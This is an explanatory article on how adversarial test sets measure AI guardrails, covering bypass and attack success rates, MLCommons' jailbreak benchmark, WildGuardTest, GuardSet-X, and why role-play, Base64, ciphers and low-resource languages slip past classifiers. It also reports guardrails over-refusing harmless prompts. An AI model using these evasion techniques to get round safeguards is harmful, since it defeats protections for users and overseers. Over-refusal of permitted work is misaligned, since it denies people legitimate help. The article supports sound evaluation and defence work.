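# Adversarial test sets for AI guardrails: measuring how often constructed attacks get through

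## What is a bypass rate, and how does it differ from a miss rate on openly harmful prompts?

A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop people from using a language model, the program behind a chatbot or AI agent, to cause harm. Some guardrails are separate software that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Developers build others into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. The simplest test of a guardrail is to send it openly harmful requests and count how many it stops. A good guardrail may stop nearly all of them.

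People who want forbidden material can disguise their requests, which is commonly called jailbreaking. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) cites a forthcoming revision of the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, whose drafters accept that nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely and aim to make them rarer and less damaging. Researchers measure how often a disguised request gets through, compared with the same request made openly, by using adversarial test sets, which are collections of disguised requests built for this purpose.

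Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give out lemon cake recipes. "Give me a recipe for lemon cake" then counts as a plain harmful prompt, because it asks openly. If a tester reworks that sentence into a constructed attack, the original is called the seed prompt and the method of reworking it is called a tactic. In role-play, the tester sets the request inside a fiction, such as a scene where a retired baker talks about her work. In encoding, the tester rewrites the request in a form that safety training rarely covers, such as a cipher or a language with little text online. In multi-turn escalation, the tester starts with innocent questions about flour and moves towards the recipe one message at a time.

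### Where a guardrail can sit

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails, sorts them by whether they act before the model receives the prompt, while it is computing, or after it has answered. An input classifier reads the prompt before the model does and either allows or blocks it. Blocking takes little compute because the large model never has to run. But the classifier sees only the request, and a well-disguised request may contain nothing it can recognise as harmful.

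An output classifier reads the answer, often together with the prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives an example of when one is needed, in which an innocent-looking request to an image generator yields an inappropriate picture. The testing firm ran this comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guardrail models were among those compared. Checking the output also helps because a lemon cake recipe looks much the same however the user asked for it. However, the system may have to delay the answer until the check finishes.

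Trained refusal is a behavior the model itself learns when developers reward it for declining harmful requests. The model gives no verdict separate from its answer, so a tester has to read the answer to learn that a refusal failed.

A jailbreak detector looks for signs of an attack, regardless of what the attack asks for. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier for user prompts, is one example. A perplexity filter is a much cruder one. It computes how improbable a prompt is as ordinary text and blocks the most improbable prompts, so it suits attacks that append machine-generated gibberish and little else. When Wang and colleagues tested one on nine sets of attacks, it let through 62% of the gibberish attacks and every prompt in the other eight sets. Some detectors read the model's internal activations or gradients, so only someone with access to the model's weights can run them.

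### Four rates

Four fractions cover most of what testers report.

- Miss rate = plain harmful prompts that the guardrail lets through ÷ all plain harmful prompts sent
- Bypass rate = constructed attacks that the guardrail lets through ÷ all constructed attacks sent
- Attack success rate = constructed attacks after which the whole system produces harmful output ÷ all constructed attacks sent
- False positive rate = harmless prompts that the guardrail blocks ÷ all harmless prompts sent

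Miss rate and bypass rate are the same calculation on different prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation that makes this exact. They treat an attack as a function τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt τ(P), and the plain prompt is the special case in which τ changes nothing. For a guardrail G and n seeds, then:

rate(τ) = (number of seeds Pᵢ for which G allows τ(Pᵢ)) ÷ n

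With a real tactic in place of τ this is the bypass rate. With the do-nothing function it is the miss rate.

Attack success has a stricter condition. Wang and colleagues formally define an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange *and* a judge finds the response harmful. The judge can be a person or a model, and both make errors.

The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues call the bypass rate the "pass guardrail rate", as does *SelfGrader* (2026). *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a "defence success rate", which is one minus the bypass rate. Artificial Analysis reports recall, the share of unsafe content caught, and specificity, the share of safe content allowed, so one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Most papers shorten attack success rate to ASR, but in *ConceptGuard* (2025) ASR stands for "attack *safety* rate", the share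 of unsafe prompts that the model's own safeguards block, so a higher number is better.

### A thousand seeds

Suppose a tester has 1,000 seed prompts, turns each into one constructed attack, and sends both versions to an input classifier, once each. The classifier catches 950 of the plain prompts and misses 50. Of the attacks it catches 700 and lets 300 through. Because every attack has a plain twin, the tester can cross the two results:

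| | Attack caught | Attack passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version caught | 680 | 270 | 950 |
| Plain version missed | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. The bypass rate is 300/1,000, or 30%.

In the top row, 270 of the 950 seeds that the classifier caught when they were plain got through in disguise, or 28.4%. This figure isolates the effect of the disguise, because the other 30 attacks that passed came from seeds that also passed when plain. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which mined chat logs for the tactics that users try, in effect defines jailbreaking this way, as revising harmful prompts that currently draw a safe response. A study that first discards the seeds its target fails to refuse would get about 28.4%, instead of the 30% it would get by keeping them all. The two rates are close here, but the gap grows when the miss rate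 is high, so a reader comparing two papers has to find out which denominator each one used.

The bottom row is easy to overlook. In 20 cases the disguise backfired, and the classifier caught an attack whose plain version it had missed. So the 25-point difference between the bypass rate and the miss rate is a net figure, 270 seeds lost to disguise less 20 recovered. (MLCommons, the industry consortium behind *AILuminate Security*, subtracts in a similar way at the level of the whole system and calls the result the resilience gap; in MLCommons' own illustration, a fall from 80% safe responses to 60% is a gap of 20 points.)

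The example gives each seed one attack and one try, but real studies seldom do. *DecipherGuard* applied ten types of attack to 1,879 unsafe prompts, producing 18,790 attacks. If 30% of such a set got through, those 5,637 attacks could come from as few as 564 seeds, if the same seeds passed in nearly every form, or from all 1,879. A bypass rate per attack therefore does not show how many seeds have at least one disguise that works. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates usually count goals met, regardless of how many attempts each took. They found that in a well-known comparison of two attack methods, the one with a success rate of 89% had 392 responses per prompt to choose from, while the one with 31% had one. Such rates measure different things, so comparing them does not show which method is better.

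### What a mixed test set hides

Many safety benchmarks mix plain and disguised prompts. For example, a benchmark might contain 900 plain harmful prompts and 100 disguised ones. If the same classifier misses 5% of the plain prompts (45) and 30% of the disguised ones (30), the benchmark's operator publishes a combined miss rate of 75/1,000, or 7.5%.

Nothing in that arithmetic is wrong, but 7.5% describes neither kind of prompt. It is a weighted average, and the weights come from whoever assembled the benchmark. If w is the disguised share of the set, then

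pooled rate = (1 − w) × miss rate + w × bypass rate

An even mix would give 17.5% for the same classifier. A benchmark's mix can therefore make a guardrail look better or worse even if the guardrail hasn't changed, and a buyer who expects determined users learns very little from the 7.5%.

A pooled score can hide a classifier's weakness on disguised prompts. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) published F1 scores for a range of classifiers on plain prompts, on disguised prompts and on both together. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocked prompts that were harmful. Llama-Guard2, a classifier that Meta released in 2024, scored 85.6 on plain prompts and 46.1 on disguised ones. Its pooled score of 70.9 makes it look mediocre overall, although it was decent on plain prompts and poor on disguised ones. Artificial Analysis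 later averaged F1 across three test sets, including this one, and its headline figure did not separate plain from disguised prompts.

### From a passed prompt to a harmful answer

In the running example 300 attacks get past the classifier. They then reach a language model, which may refuse. If the model gives a harmful answer to half of what reaches it, 150 attacks end in harm, and the attack success rate is 150/1,000, or 15%. For an input classifier in general:

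attack success rate = bypass rate × share of passed attacks that the model answers harmfully

The 30% measures the classifier alone, while the 15% also depends on this particular model and will change if the operator swaps the model.

The attack success rate with the same filter can vary widely depending on the model it protects. Rao and colleagues used Llama-Guard2 to filter both prompts and responses for two versions of Tulu-2, a 2023-era model, and tested them with 2,000 disguised harmful prompts. The attacks succeeded 53.1% of the time with the ordinary version and 1.9% of the time with a version that had extra safety training on disguised prompts. The low figure is mostly due to the safety-trained model itself, since only 2.3% of the attacks succeeded against it without a filter.

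The tests in *SoK* separate the two levels more fully. Wang and colleagues ran guardrails against nine sets of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response the top score for harm. These are averages over the nine sets:

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard, before the model | 70.4% | 22.7% |
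| Llama Guard, after the model | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Prompt Guard, before the model | 59.7% | 16.3% |

When Llama Guard screened prompts before they reached the model, it let through seven in ten attacks, but fewer than a quarter of all attacks led to harm. Llama Guard contributed little to that low rate, which was only one point higher without any guardrail. When Wang and colleagues used it to screen the model's outputs instead, its bypass rate fell by two thirds but the rate of harm stayed the same. The bypass rate fell because, for output classifiers, it counts only harmful content that gets through, not refusals, and so equals the attack success rate. Bypass rates for input and output classifiers therefore should not be ranked together. Ranking by bypass rate would put Llama Guard as an output classifier well ahead of Prompt Guard, while ranking by attack success would reverse the order.

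One of the same results is more extreme. On harmful prompts in Bengali, the input version of WildGuard (the classifier from Rao and colleagues' paper) let through 79.7%. Attack success was 4.4% both with and without the classifier, so the classifier had no effect that the test could detect. The unguarded model either refused the other prompts or answered them too poorly to earn the top score for harm.

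In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent disguised versions of 300 unsafe household instructions to a simulated robot. They recorded how often the guardrail never intervened and how often the hazard occurred in the simulation. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the text of the instruction, the averages were 40.0% and 20.1%, so almost exactly half of what passed the guardrail led to the hazard, as in the running example. In some of the remaining cases, the robot accepted the dangerous instruction but failed to carry it out. A more capable robot could therefore raise the 20.1% with no change in the guardrail.

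### The four cells

A guardrail that blocked every prompt would have a miss rate and a bypass rate of zero. It would also be useless, which is why testers need harmless prompts as well, and harmless prompts too can be plain or disguised. The result is a grid of four cells:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Share let through: miss rate | Share let through: bypass rate |
| Harmless | Share blocked: false positive rate on plain prompts | Share blocked: false positive rate on disguised prompts |

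Attack success rate belongs to the harmful and disguised cell too, with the judge looking at the system's final output.

*WildTeaming at Scale* introduced a training set with all four kinds of prompt, and *WildGuard* has a test set on the same plan. Harmless plain prompts include ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Harmless disguised prompts are innocent requests wrapped in the same role-play and hypothetical framing that attackers use. Without them, a classifier that blocks anything resembling a role-play would earn an excellent bypass rate, and nobody would notice that it also blocks people writing fiction. *aiXamine* (2025) uses *WildGuard*'s harmless prompts, both plain and disguised, to test models for excessive caution.

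In their experiment with Tulu-2, Rao and colleagues also sent 250 harmless disguised prompts through each filter, and the refusal rate varied widely. With WildGuard, the system refused one of them (0.4%), while attack success fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. With the stricter version of Aegis-Guard, another open classifier, it refused 40 (16%), and attack success was still 12.4%.

A false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts are tested, just as a pooled miss rate depends on the mix of harmful prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard blocked 11 of 805 everyday instructions (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts designed to provoke needless refusals (2.2%), or 33 of 1,805 overall (1.8%). Two jailbreak detectors in the same test blocked one and three of the 1,805 prompts. The paper attributes those low figures to more permissive detection rules, which also rejected fewer of the attacks.

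## How large is the gap between plain and disguised requests?

In October 2025 MLCommons gave the same harmful requests, first openly and then in disguise, to 39 open-weight text models, which anyone can download and run. On average the models answered 79.89% of the plain requests safely and 60.07% of the disguised ones, a resilience gap of about 20 points. Unsafe answers rose from about 20% to 40%. Both averages use the same underlying requests, so a difference in topics cannot explain the gap.

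### How MLCommons ran the test

For the AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5, a draft release, Goel and colleagues took 1,200 seed prompts from AILuminate, the consortium's existing safety benchmark. The seed prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. The prompts' writers imagined two kinds of user, an unsophisticated one and one who knows the subject and asks explicitly.

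The testers sent each seed to a model unchanged. A judge, itself a language model, then labelled the answer as violating or not violating AILuminate's safety standard. Next, a program rewrote every seed once for each tactic on a fixed list, and the testers sent those versions too. The same judge labelled the new answers, with the original seed in front of it for context. With N seeds and T tactics:

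resilience gap = (safe answers to plain seeds ÷ N) − (safe answers to attacks ÷ (N × T))

The test set combines every tactic with every seed request, so the 20-point gap can't come from pairing the best disguises with the requests that models handle worst. One judge scored all the answers, so differences between judges can't explain it either. But that judge made frequent errors, and if it erred more often on answers to disguised prompts, those errors may account for some of the gap.

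Each tactic was a single message that either wrapped the seed in a template, such as a fictional scene, or encoded it. Goel and colleagues left out attacks that a computer optimises against the target, and they withheld the names of the tactics and models.

Goel and colleagues started from the top 100 open-weight models on a public leaderboard in late August 2025, gave priority to those that a hosting company already offered, and skipped any that failed to run. The average therefore describes models that were easy to test at that time. They acknowledge that the newest hosted models might be harder to attack successfully.

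The seeds also came from AILuminate's public practice set. Training a model on those prompts would probably have raised its score on plain requests more than its score under attack, widening the gap without making the model worse. MLCommons intends to use hidden seeds in version 1.0.

These rates describe whole systems. The attack success rate for disguised requests, meaning the share that ended in an unsafe answer, was 40%, and the equivalent rate for plain requests was 20%. The judge counts an answer as safe whether the model refused or was confused by the disguise. An encoding so obscure that the model replies with nonsense therefore narrows the gap, even though no safeguard blocked the request.

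### What happened to individual models

Every one of the 39 models scored worse under attack. To make the scores readable, MLCommons converts them into five grades, most of them set relative to a reference model. On the results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the boundaries lie at these shares of unsafe answers:

| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to 7.7% |
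| Good | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 46.3% or more |

The limit for Excellent is an absolute 0.1%. The other boundaries are fixed multiples of the reference model's rate, which works out at about 15.4%. On this scale, the average for the 39 models moves from Good to Fair.

Thirty-five of the 39 models lost at least one grade on disguised requests, with 29 dropping one grade and six dropping two. Five of those six went from Good to Poor, so their share of unsafe answers at least doubled, from no more than 23.1% to at least 46.3%. The sixth went from Very Good to Fair, so its share at least tripled. None of the three models that earned Very Good on plain requests kept that grade.

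The four models that kept their grade still scored lower. The Good band is about 15 points wide, so a model near the top can lose a dozen points and still be graded Good. The scores therefore show the size of the gap better than the grades, which mainly show that the drop was widespread.

### The gap by hazard

Goel and colleagues report safe-response rates by hazard. The last column below divides the drop in each rate, from plain to disguised requests, by the plain-request rate to give the net share of safe answers that disguise removed.

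| Hazard | Plain, % safe | Disguised, % safe | Fall in points | Share of safe answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90 | 63.19 | 25.71 | 29% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90 | 56.38 | 23.51 | 29% |
| Defamation | 81.77 | 58.50 | 23.27 | 28% |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.26 | 59.99 | 22.27 | 27% |
| Intellectual property | 88.13 | 65.87 | 22.26 | 25% |
| Privacy | 85.15 | 63.81 | 21.34 | 25% |
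| Specialized advice | 84.90 | 64.58 | 20.32 | 24% |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.92 | 61.93 | 19.99 | 24% |
| Violent crimes | 75.18 | 55.85 | 19.33 | 26% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.33 | 59.15 | 18.18 | 24% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92 | 58.67 | 15.25 | 21% |
| Sexual content | 59.28 | 52.87 | 6.41 | 11% |
| All | 79.89 | 60.07 | 19.81 | 25% |

The fall ranges from 6 to 26 points across the twelve hazards, but eleven of them are within 6 points of the average. Goel and colleagues conclude that a few hazards alone do not account for the overall result.

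Part of the spread between hazards comes from differences in how often models answered the plain prompts safely. Models already answered two in five of the plain sexual-content prompts unsafely, so fewer safe answers could become unsafe. Dividing each gap by the share of plain prompts answered safely brings the other eleven hazards closer together, between 21% and 29%. Sexual content is still well below them at 11%, so its low starting rate doesn't fully explain the difference.

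Disguising the requests also narrowed the differences between hazards. The highest and lowest hazard scores were 30 points apart on plain requests and 13 points apart on disguised ones. Hate had the highest score on plain requests and lost the most when requests were disguised. A high score on plain requests about one hazard was therefore a poor predictor of how well the models handled disguised requests about it.

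Comparing two models by their gaps also requires knowing their starting safety rates. A model that goes from 60% safe on plain requests to 50% on disguised ones has a gap of 10 points, while another that goes from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20. A buyer who looked only at the gap would pick the first model, even though the second is far safer under attack. MLCommons publishes both rates along with the gap.

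### The gap by tactic

Effects varied more between tactics than between hazards. Goel and colleagues numbered the tactics in order of effect, and the numbers go up to at least 19. The first two had a large effect across the 39 models, and Tactic 19 had almost none. But every tactic except Tactic 19 cut at least one model's safe-response rate by more than 30 percentage points, so a disguise that most models resisted could still work very well on one of them.

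For every tactic except the strongest, though, at least one model gave more safe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. (This follows the paper's chart, which defines a positive change as a safer result, although the paper's text states the reverse.) No model gave more safe answers to disguised requests overall, so the models that did better under one tactic did worse under others.

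The benchmark counts each tactic equally, so its headline figure depends on which tactics are on the list. Suppose a list has ten tactics. Two of them cut a model's safe-response rate by 60 points each, and the other eight cut it by 10 points each. The average gap is

(2 × 60 + 8 × 10) ÷ 10 = 20 points

If the testers drop four of the weak tactics, the gap becomes 160 ÷ 6, or about 27 points. If they instead add ten tactics that do nothing, it becomes 200 ÷ 20, or 10 points. The model is the same in both cases. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker tactics in their own data dampened the impact of the few strong ones.

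The list of tactics can also change which model looks better. Suppose model A's score drops 40 points under each role-play tactic and doesn't drop under encoding, while model B's drops 10 points under role-play and 30 under encoding. With one tactic of each kind, both models have an average gap of 20 points. With three role-play tactics and one encoding tactic, A's gap is 30 and B's is 15. With one role-play tactic and three encoding tactics, A's gap is 10 and B's is 25.

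Real attackers favour tactics that work or that they have read about, so equal weights would be right only if attackers picked at random from MLCommons' list. Goel and colleagues therefore want the tactics to represent how people attack systems in practice. They also say that v0.5 is not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The 20 points are best read as the average effect of a particular collection of publicly known disguises.

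In a smaller trial with images, Goel and colleagues tested five models on 400 prompts, each pairing a picture and a short text that were hazardous only in combination. With only two attack tactics, the average safe-response rate fell 25 points, from 83.25% to 57.98%. One tactic drew unsafe answers from one model every time and from another never. The second lowered all five models' rates by 3 to 20 points. One model scored better overall under attack, which must be due to the first tactic, since the second lowered every score. Because the two tactics had such different effects, their average would be hard to apply to a third.

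A single style of rewriting can also affect many systems. When researchers rewrote harmful requests as verse, the safeguards of 31 systems were less effective.

### Version 0.7 and the missing version 1.0

MLCommons planned to publish version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. In February it published version 0.7, a method for building such a benchmark, which it describes as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026) and which contains no new scores. In early June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as the draft release, and its jailbreak page gave the 39-model result and a roadmap but no version 1.0 results. The October 2025 figures are therefore the latest on those pages.

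In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) address the problem of choosing tactics. They argue that well-publicised styles dominate existing test collections, while encodings and other less visible methods may be under-represented. They propose classifying attacks by how they manipulate the model, sampling evenly across the classes and reporting results for each class. They keep the paired design, in which testers measure a system on the seeds before attacking it.

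Sampling equally from each class still involves a choice of weights, because splitting one class into two would double its influence on the average. Maple and colleagues try to limit this by requiring the same splitting rule at each level of the classification. Reporting each class separately helps more, since an operator who expects mostly role-play can then calculate the gap for that mix.

### Separate classifiers

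WildGuardTest provides an older measurement of how much disguise weakens a classifier that screens prompts. Results for whole systems don't show this. Rao and colleagues released the test set in 2024 with the WildGuard classifier. It is part of WildGuardMix, a collection of 92,000 labelled examples that they used mostly for training.

Rao and colleagues used a language model to generate plain prompts, both harmful and harmless, then disguised such prompts with the tactics from *WildTeaming at Scale*. For the test set, they had three people label each of 1,725 prompts with responses, kept the majority label, and dropped items on which no two people agreed. Agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of a classifier's apparent errors will therefore be cases that people also disagree on.

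They scored the plain and disguised halves separately, using F1. These are the scores for recognising harmful prompts:

| Classifier | Plain | Disguised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 | 37.9 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 77.9 | 62.9 | 15.0 |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 82.0 | 74.5 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 16.3 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
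| GPT-4, prompted to classify | 93.4 | 81.6 | 11.8 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 6.2 |

All seven tools did worse on disguised prompts than on plain ones, by 6 to 40 points. The OpenAI tool's small gap doesn't show strength, because it recognised few prompts of either kind.

These are differences in F1, not bypass rates minus miss rates. F1 also counts false alarms, so a classifier can lose points by blocking harmless prompts. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a classifier that catches 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10 of the harmless ones has an F1 of 90. If it catches only 60, with the same 10 false alarms, its F1 drops to 70.6 and its bypass rate is 40%. Its F1 also drops to 70.6 if it still catches 90 but wrongly blocks 65, and then its bypass rate is 10%. The table shows that the classifiers got worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones once the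 prompts were disguised, but not how many more attacks they let through.

WildGuard had an advantage in this test because Rao and colleagues trained it on disguised prompts made by the same process as the test set. When they left the synthetic disguised prompts out of its training data, its score on the disguised half fell from 85.5 to 77.1. That is still far above Llama-Guard2's 46.1, so familiarity with these disguises explains only part of WildGuard's lead.

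Rao and colleagues tested twelve tools on classifying the model's answers rather than the requests, and all twelve scored lower on answers to disguised prompts. GPT-4's F1 score fell from 81.3 to 73.6 and Llama-Guard2's from 78.2 to 47.9. One possible reason is that an answer to a role-play prompt often continues the role-play, so the harmful part is also presented as fiction. F1 also falls when harmful items are scarcer, even if the classifier catches the same share of them and raises false alarms at the same rate, so the scores are not directly comparable if the proportion of harmful answers differs between the plain and disguised halves.

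### GuardSet-X

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent test set, with more than 100,000 items. The researchers collected more than 150 safety policies in eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break each rule, and the researchers had compliant examples written on the same topics.

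Some of these items keep the underlying request and add an attack on the guardrail itself at the end. Kang and colleagues started from three strategies: misleading the classifier about its risk categories, distracting it with an unrelated reasoning task, and giving it instructions. They then used automatic search methods to refine the added text based on feedback from models.

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others, and scored the attacked items separately from their main results by domain. They report that all 19 remained vulnerable to the optimised attacks, and that the guardrails held up better when the underlying risk was severe. MLCommons instead used a fixed list of attacks. A search that keeps whatever fools a model will tend to find a larger gap than a list drawn up in advance, so the size of one gap is a poor guide to the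 size of the other.

Detection rates vary widely by domain even when requests are not disguised. Llama Guard 4, Meta's newest classifier in the test, caught 75.9% of the unsafe cybersecurity items but only 3.8% of those that broke rules drawn from the EU AI Act. An attack could lower that second rate by at most 3.8 points, so an operator in that domain could measure a tiny gap and still have almost no protection. Granite Guardian 3B, from IBM, caught 79.3% of the same AI Act items, so an attack could lower its rate by as much as 79.3 points.

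Artificial Analysis's headline ranking of guard models pools plain and disguised prompts, so a model could rise in the ranking by improving only on plain prompts.

### Which comparisons are paired

A paired comparison tests the guardrail on each request in both plain and disguised form. An unpaired comparison uses one group of plain prompts and a separate group of disguised prompts, and the two groups may differ in more than disguise. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the plain group and 30% of the disguised group. If the disguised prompts were made from subtler requests, and the classifier would have missed 20% of those requests even in plain form, then disguise accounts for only 10 of the 25 percentage points.

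Pairing reduces random error much less than it reduces bias. In the earlier example of a thousand seeds, 270 got through only in disguise and 20 only when plain, so the difference is 25 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With two unrelated groups of a thousand prompts and the same success rates, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. A larger unpaired test would reduce that error but not the 15 points of bias.

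MLCommons' text and image tests are both fully paired, using the same seeds and the same judge for plain and disguised requests. The published results give net changes, but not how many seeds changed in each direction. GuardSet-X adds its attacks to existing requests, so its items can be paired if the analyst compares each attacked item with its own original rather than with the scores for a whole domain. Rao and colleagues made WildGuardTest's disguised half by rewriting plain prompts, but they compare the halves as groups, so their differences are side-by-side figures. Artificial Analysis' pooled average is neither paired nor side by side.

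## Why does a disguised request get through when the plain one is blocked?

A user can disguise a request for lemon cake by putting it in a story about a retired baker. The request is still readable, but the story gives the model a reason to go along with it. The user can also write the request in code, which the guardrail may be unable to read even though the model behind it can do so easily.

### Role-play puts two kinds of training in conflict

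*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an explanation that later papers still build on. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals agree for most prompts, but an attacker can write one where they conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or breaking off a story at an unlikely point. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. In the lemon cake example, the user has asked the model to stay in character as a retired baker, who would have no reason to refuse.

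Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, to maximise a score that in simplified form is:

training score = reward for good answers − penalty for drifting from the earlier model + credit for predicting ordinary text

The last two terms keep the model close to what it learned before safety training. A bigger model trained on more data would still have these terms in its objective, so Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove the conflict.

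Testers checked this explanation by changing the part of each attack that was supposed to make it work. GPT-4 answered one of 32 plain harmful prompts. It answered seven when an attack dictated how the reply should open, but only two when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. A second attack, which ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal, got eight answers, and none when the testers reversed its rules. The counts are small, but both comparisons fit the explanation.

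Wei and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's internal activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined those of three open chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, and called the difference between the two averages a "harmfulness direction". They computed a "refusal direction" the same way from refused and accepted prompts.

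To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were different, researchers added each one to the models' activations while asking whether various harmless prompts could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

Zhao and colleagues then scored prompts that had already beaten each model. If competing objectives explain the failure, the model should still register such a prompt as harmful even as it answers. The table gives the percentage that each model still placed on the harmful side:

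| Disguise | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Machine-generated suffixes | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

The templates fit the 2023 explanation well on two of the three models. Persuasive rewording, the category closest to claimed authority, fits it less well, because in 25% to 58% of cases the model's internal score had moved to the harmless side. That makes sense for a user who claims to be the company's head baker, since the claim changes what kind of request it appears to be and the model may not classify it as harmful. However, the comparison has no harmless requests in the same templates, so a score that reacted only to the templates would produce the same results.

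*HARC* (2026) also found separate harmfulness and refusal signals, which diverged most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It hypothesizes that some attacks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harmfulness signal is present.

A similar mismatch appears in larger models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the AI safety centre CeSIA, compared how models responded to prompts with how the same models classified them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses contradicted its classifications on about 30% of prompts, and those of Mistral Large and Grok-2 did so on over 50%. These figures include harmless prompts that a model refused, so they overstate how often a model answers a prompt it has classified as harmful.

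### Encodings reach beyond what safety training covered

Wei and colleagues call their second mechanism mismatched generalization. A model first learns from an enormous body of text that includes many languages and encodings. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and most of them look like ordinary requests. So the model may be able to read a coded request for lemon cake without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

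Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 harmful prompts when both request and reply were in Base64, and one when both were in plain text. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, answered 12 in Base64 and none in plain text.

Claude v1.3 also refused every role-play attack in the study, and even a harmless control request in the same role-play frames. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. If so, that training did not carry over to requests encoded in Base64.

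The evidence for this mechanism is still indirect because the companies do not publish their safety training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two mechanisms a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims that attacks combining several tactics further support mismatched generalization.

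### The classifier may be unable to read the request

In mismatched generalization, one model understands the request but fails to refuse it. When the guardrail is a separate classifier, it may simply be too small to decode a request that the large model can. Operators tend to use small classifiers because they run on every message.

*DecipherGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter classifier, caught 81.64% of unsafe prompts written plainly. It caught 32.73% of the same prompts when they were translated into Zulu, 4.84% when they were written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and 2.55% when they were encoded in Base64.

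The researchers then put a decoder in front of the classifier, which turned all three forms back into English. Across their ten attack types, the catch rate rose from 57.65% to 76.23% with no change to the classifier. If the whole gain came from the three encoded types, their average catch rate rose from about 13% to about 75%, which is close to the rate for plain prompts. So the classifier could recognise most of these requests as harmful once it could read them. (Fine-tuning the classifier on attacks helped even more overall, but every fine-tuning example was an attack with the label "unsafe", so the classifier may partly have learned to spot the disguises.)

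A decoder helps only with encodings its builders anticipated. Wei and colleagues argue more generally for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A proof cited in *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supports this by showing that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate adversarial from benign prompts in every case.

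Their own experiment tested whether a guard that passes an encoded prompt fails to register its content or registers it and passes the prompt anyway. They trained a simple detector on the internal activations that plain prompts produce in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, then applied it to the activations from encoded prompts. If the detector can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the guard's activations still represent the content.

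The content of a prompt survived when invisible characters were inserted between its letters. About 8 in 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3, and 7 in 100 for WildGuard, were recognisable inside the guard but still got a verdict of "safe". A decoder would not necessarily fix those cases, because the information was already present in the guard. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the guard used that information to reach its verdict.

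The two guards blocked at most 2 in 100 harmful prompts written in genuine ciphers, and the method couldn't show whether either guard had read them. An early analysis had suggested that Llama Guard 3 recognised and passed 77 in 100 prompts in one letter-shift cipher. Zhang and colleagues discarded that result because the guard's underlying model couldn't decode the cipher at all. The detector had probably picked up surface features of the text. The same model failed completely on 12 of the 19 encodings in the study, so failure to read the text is the most likely explanation for why most ciphers got through.

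### The classifier may have learned words instead of meaning

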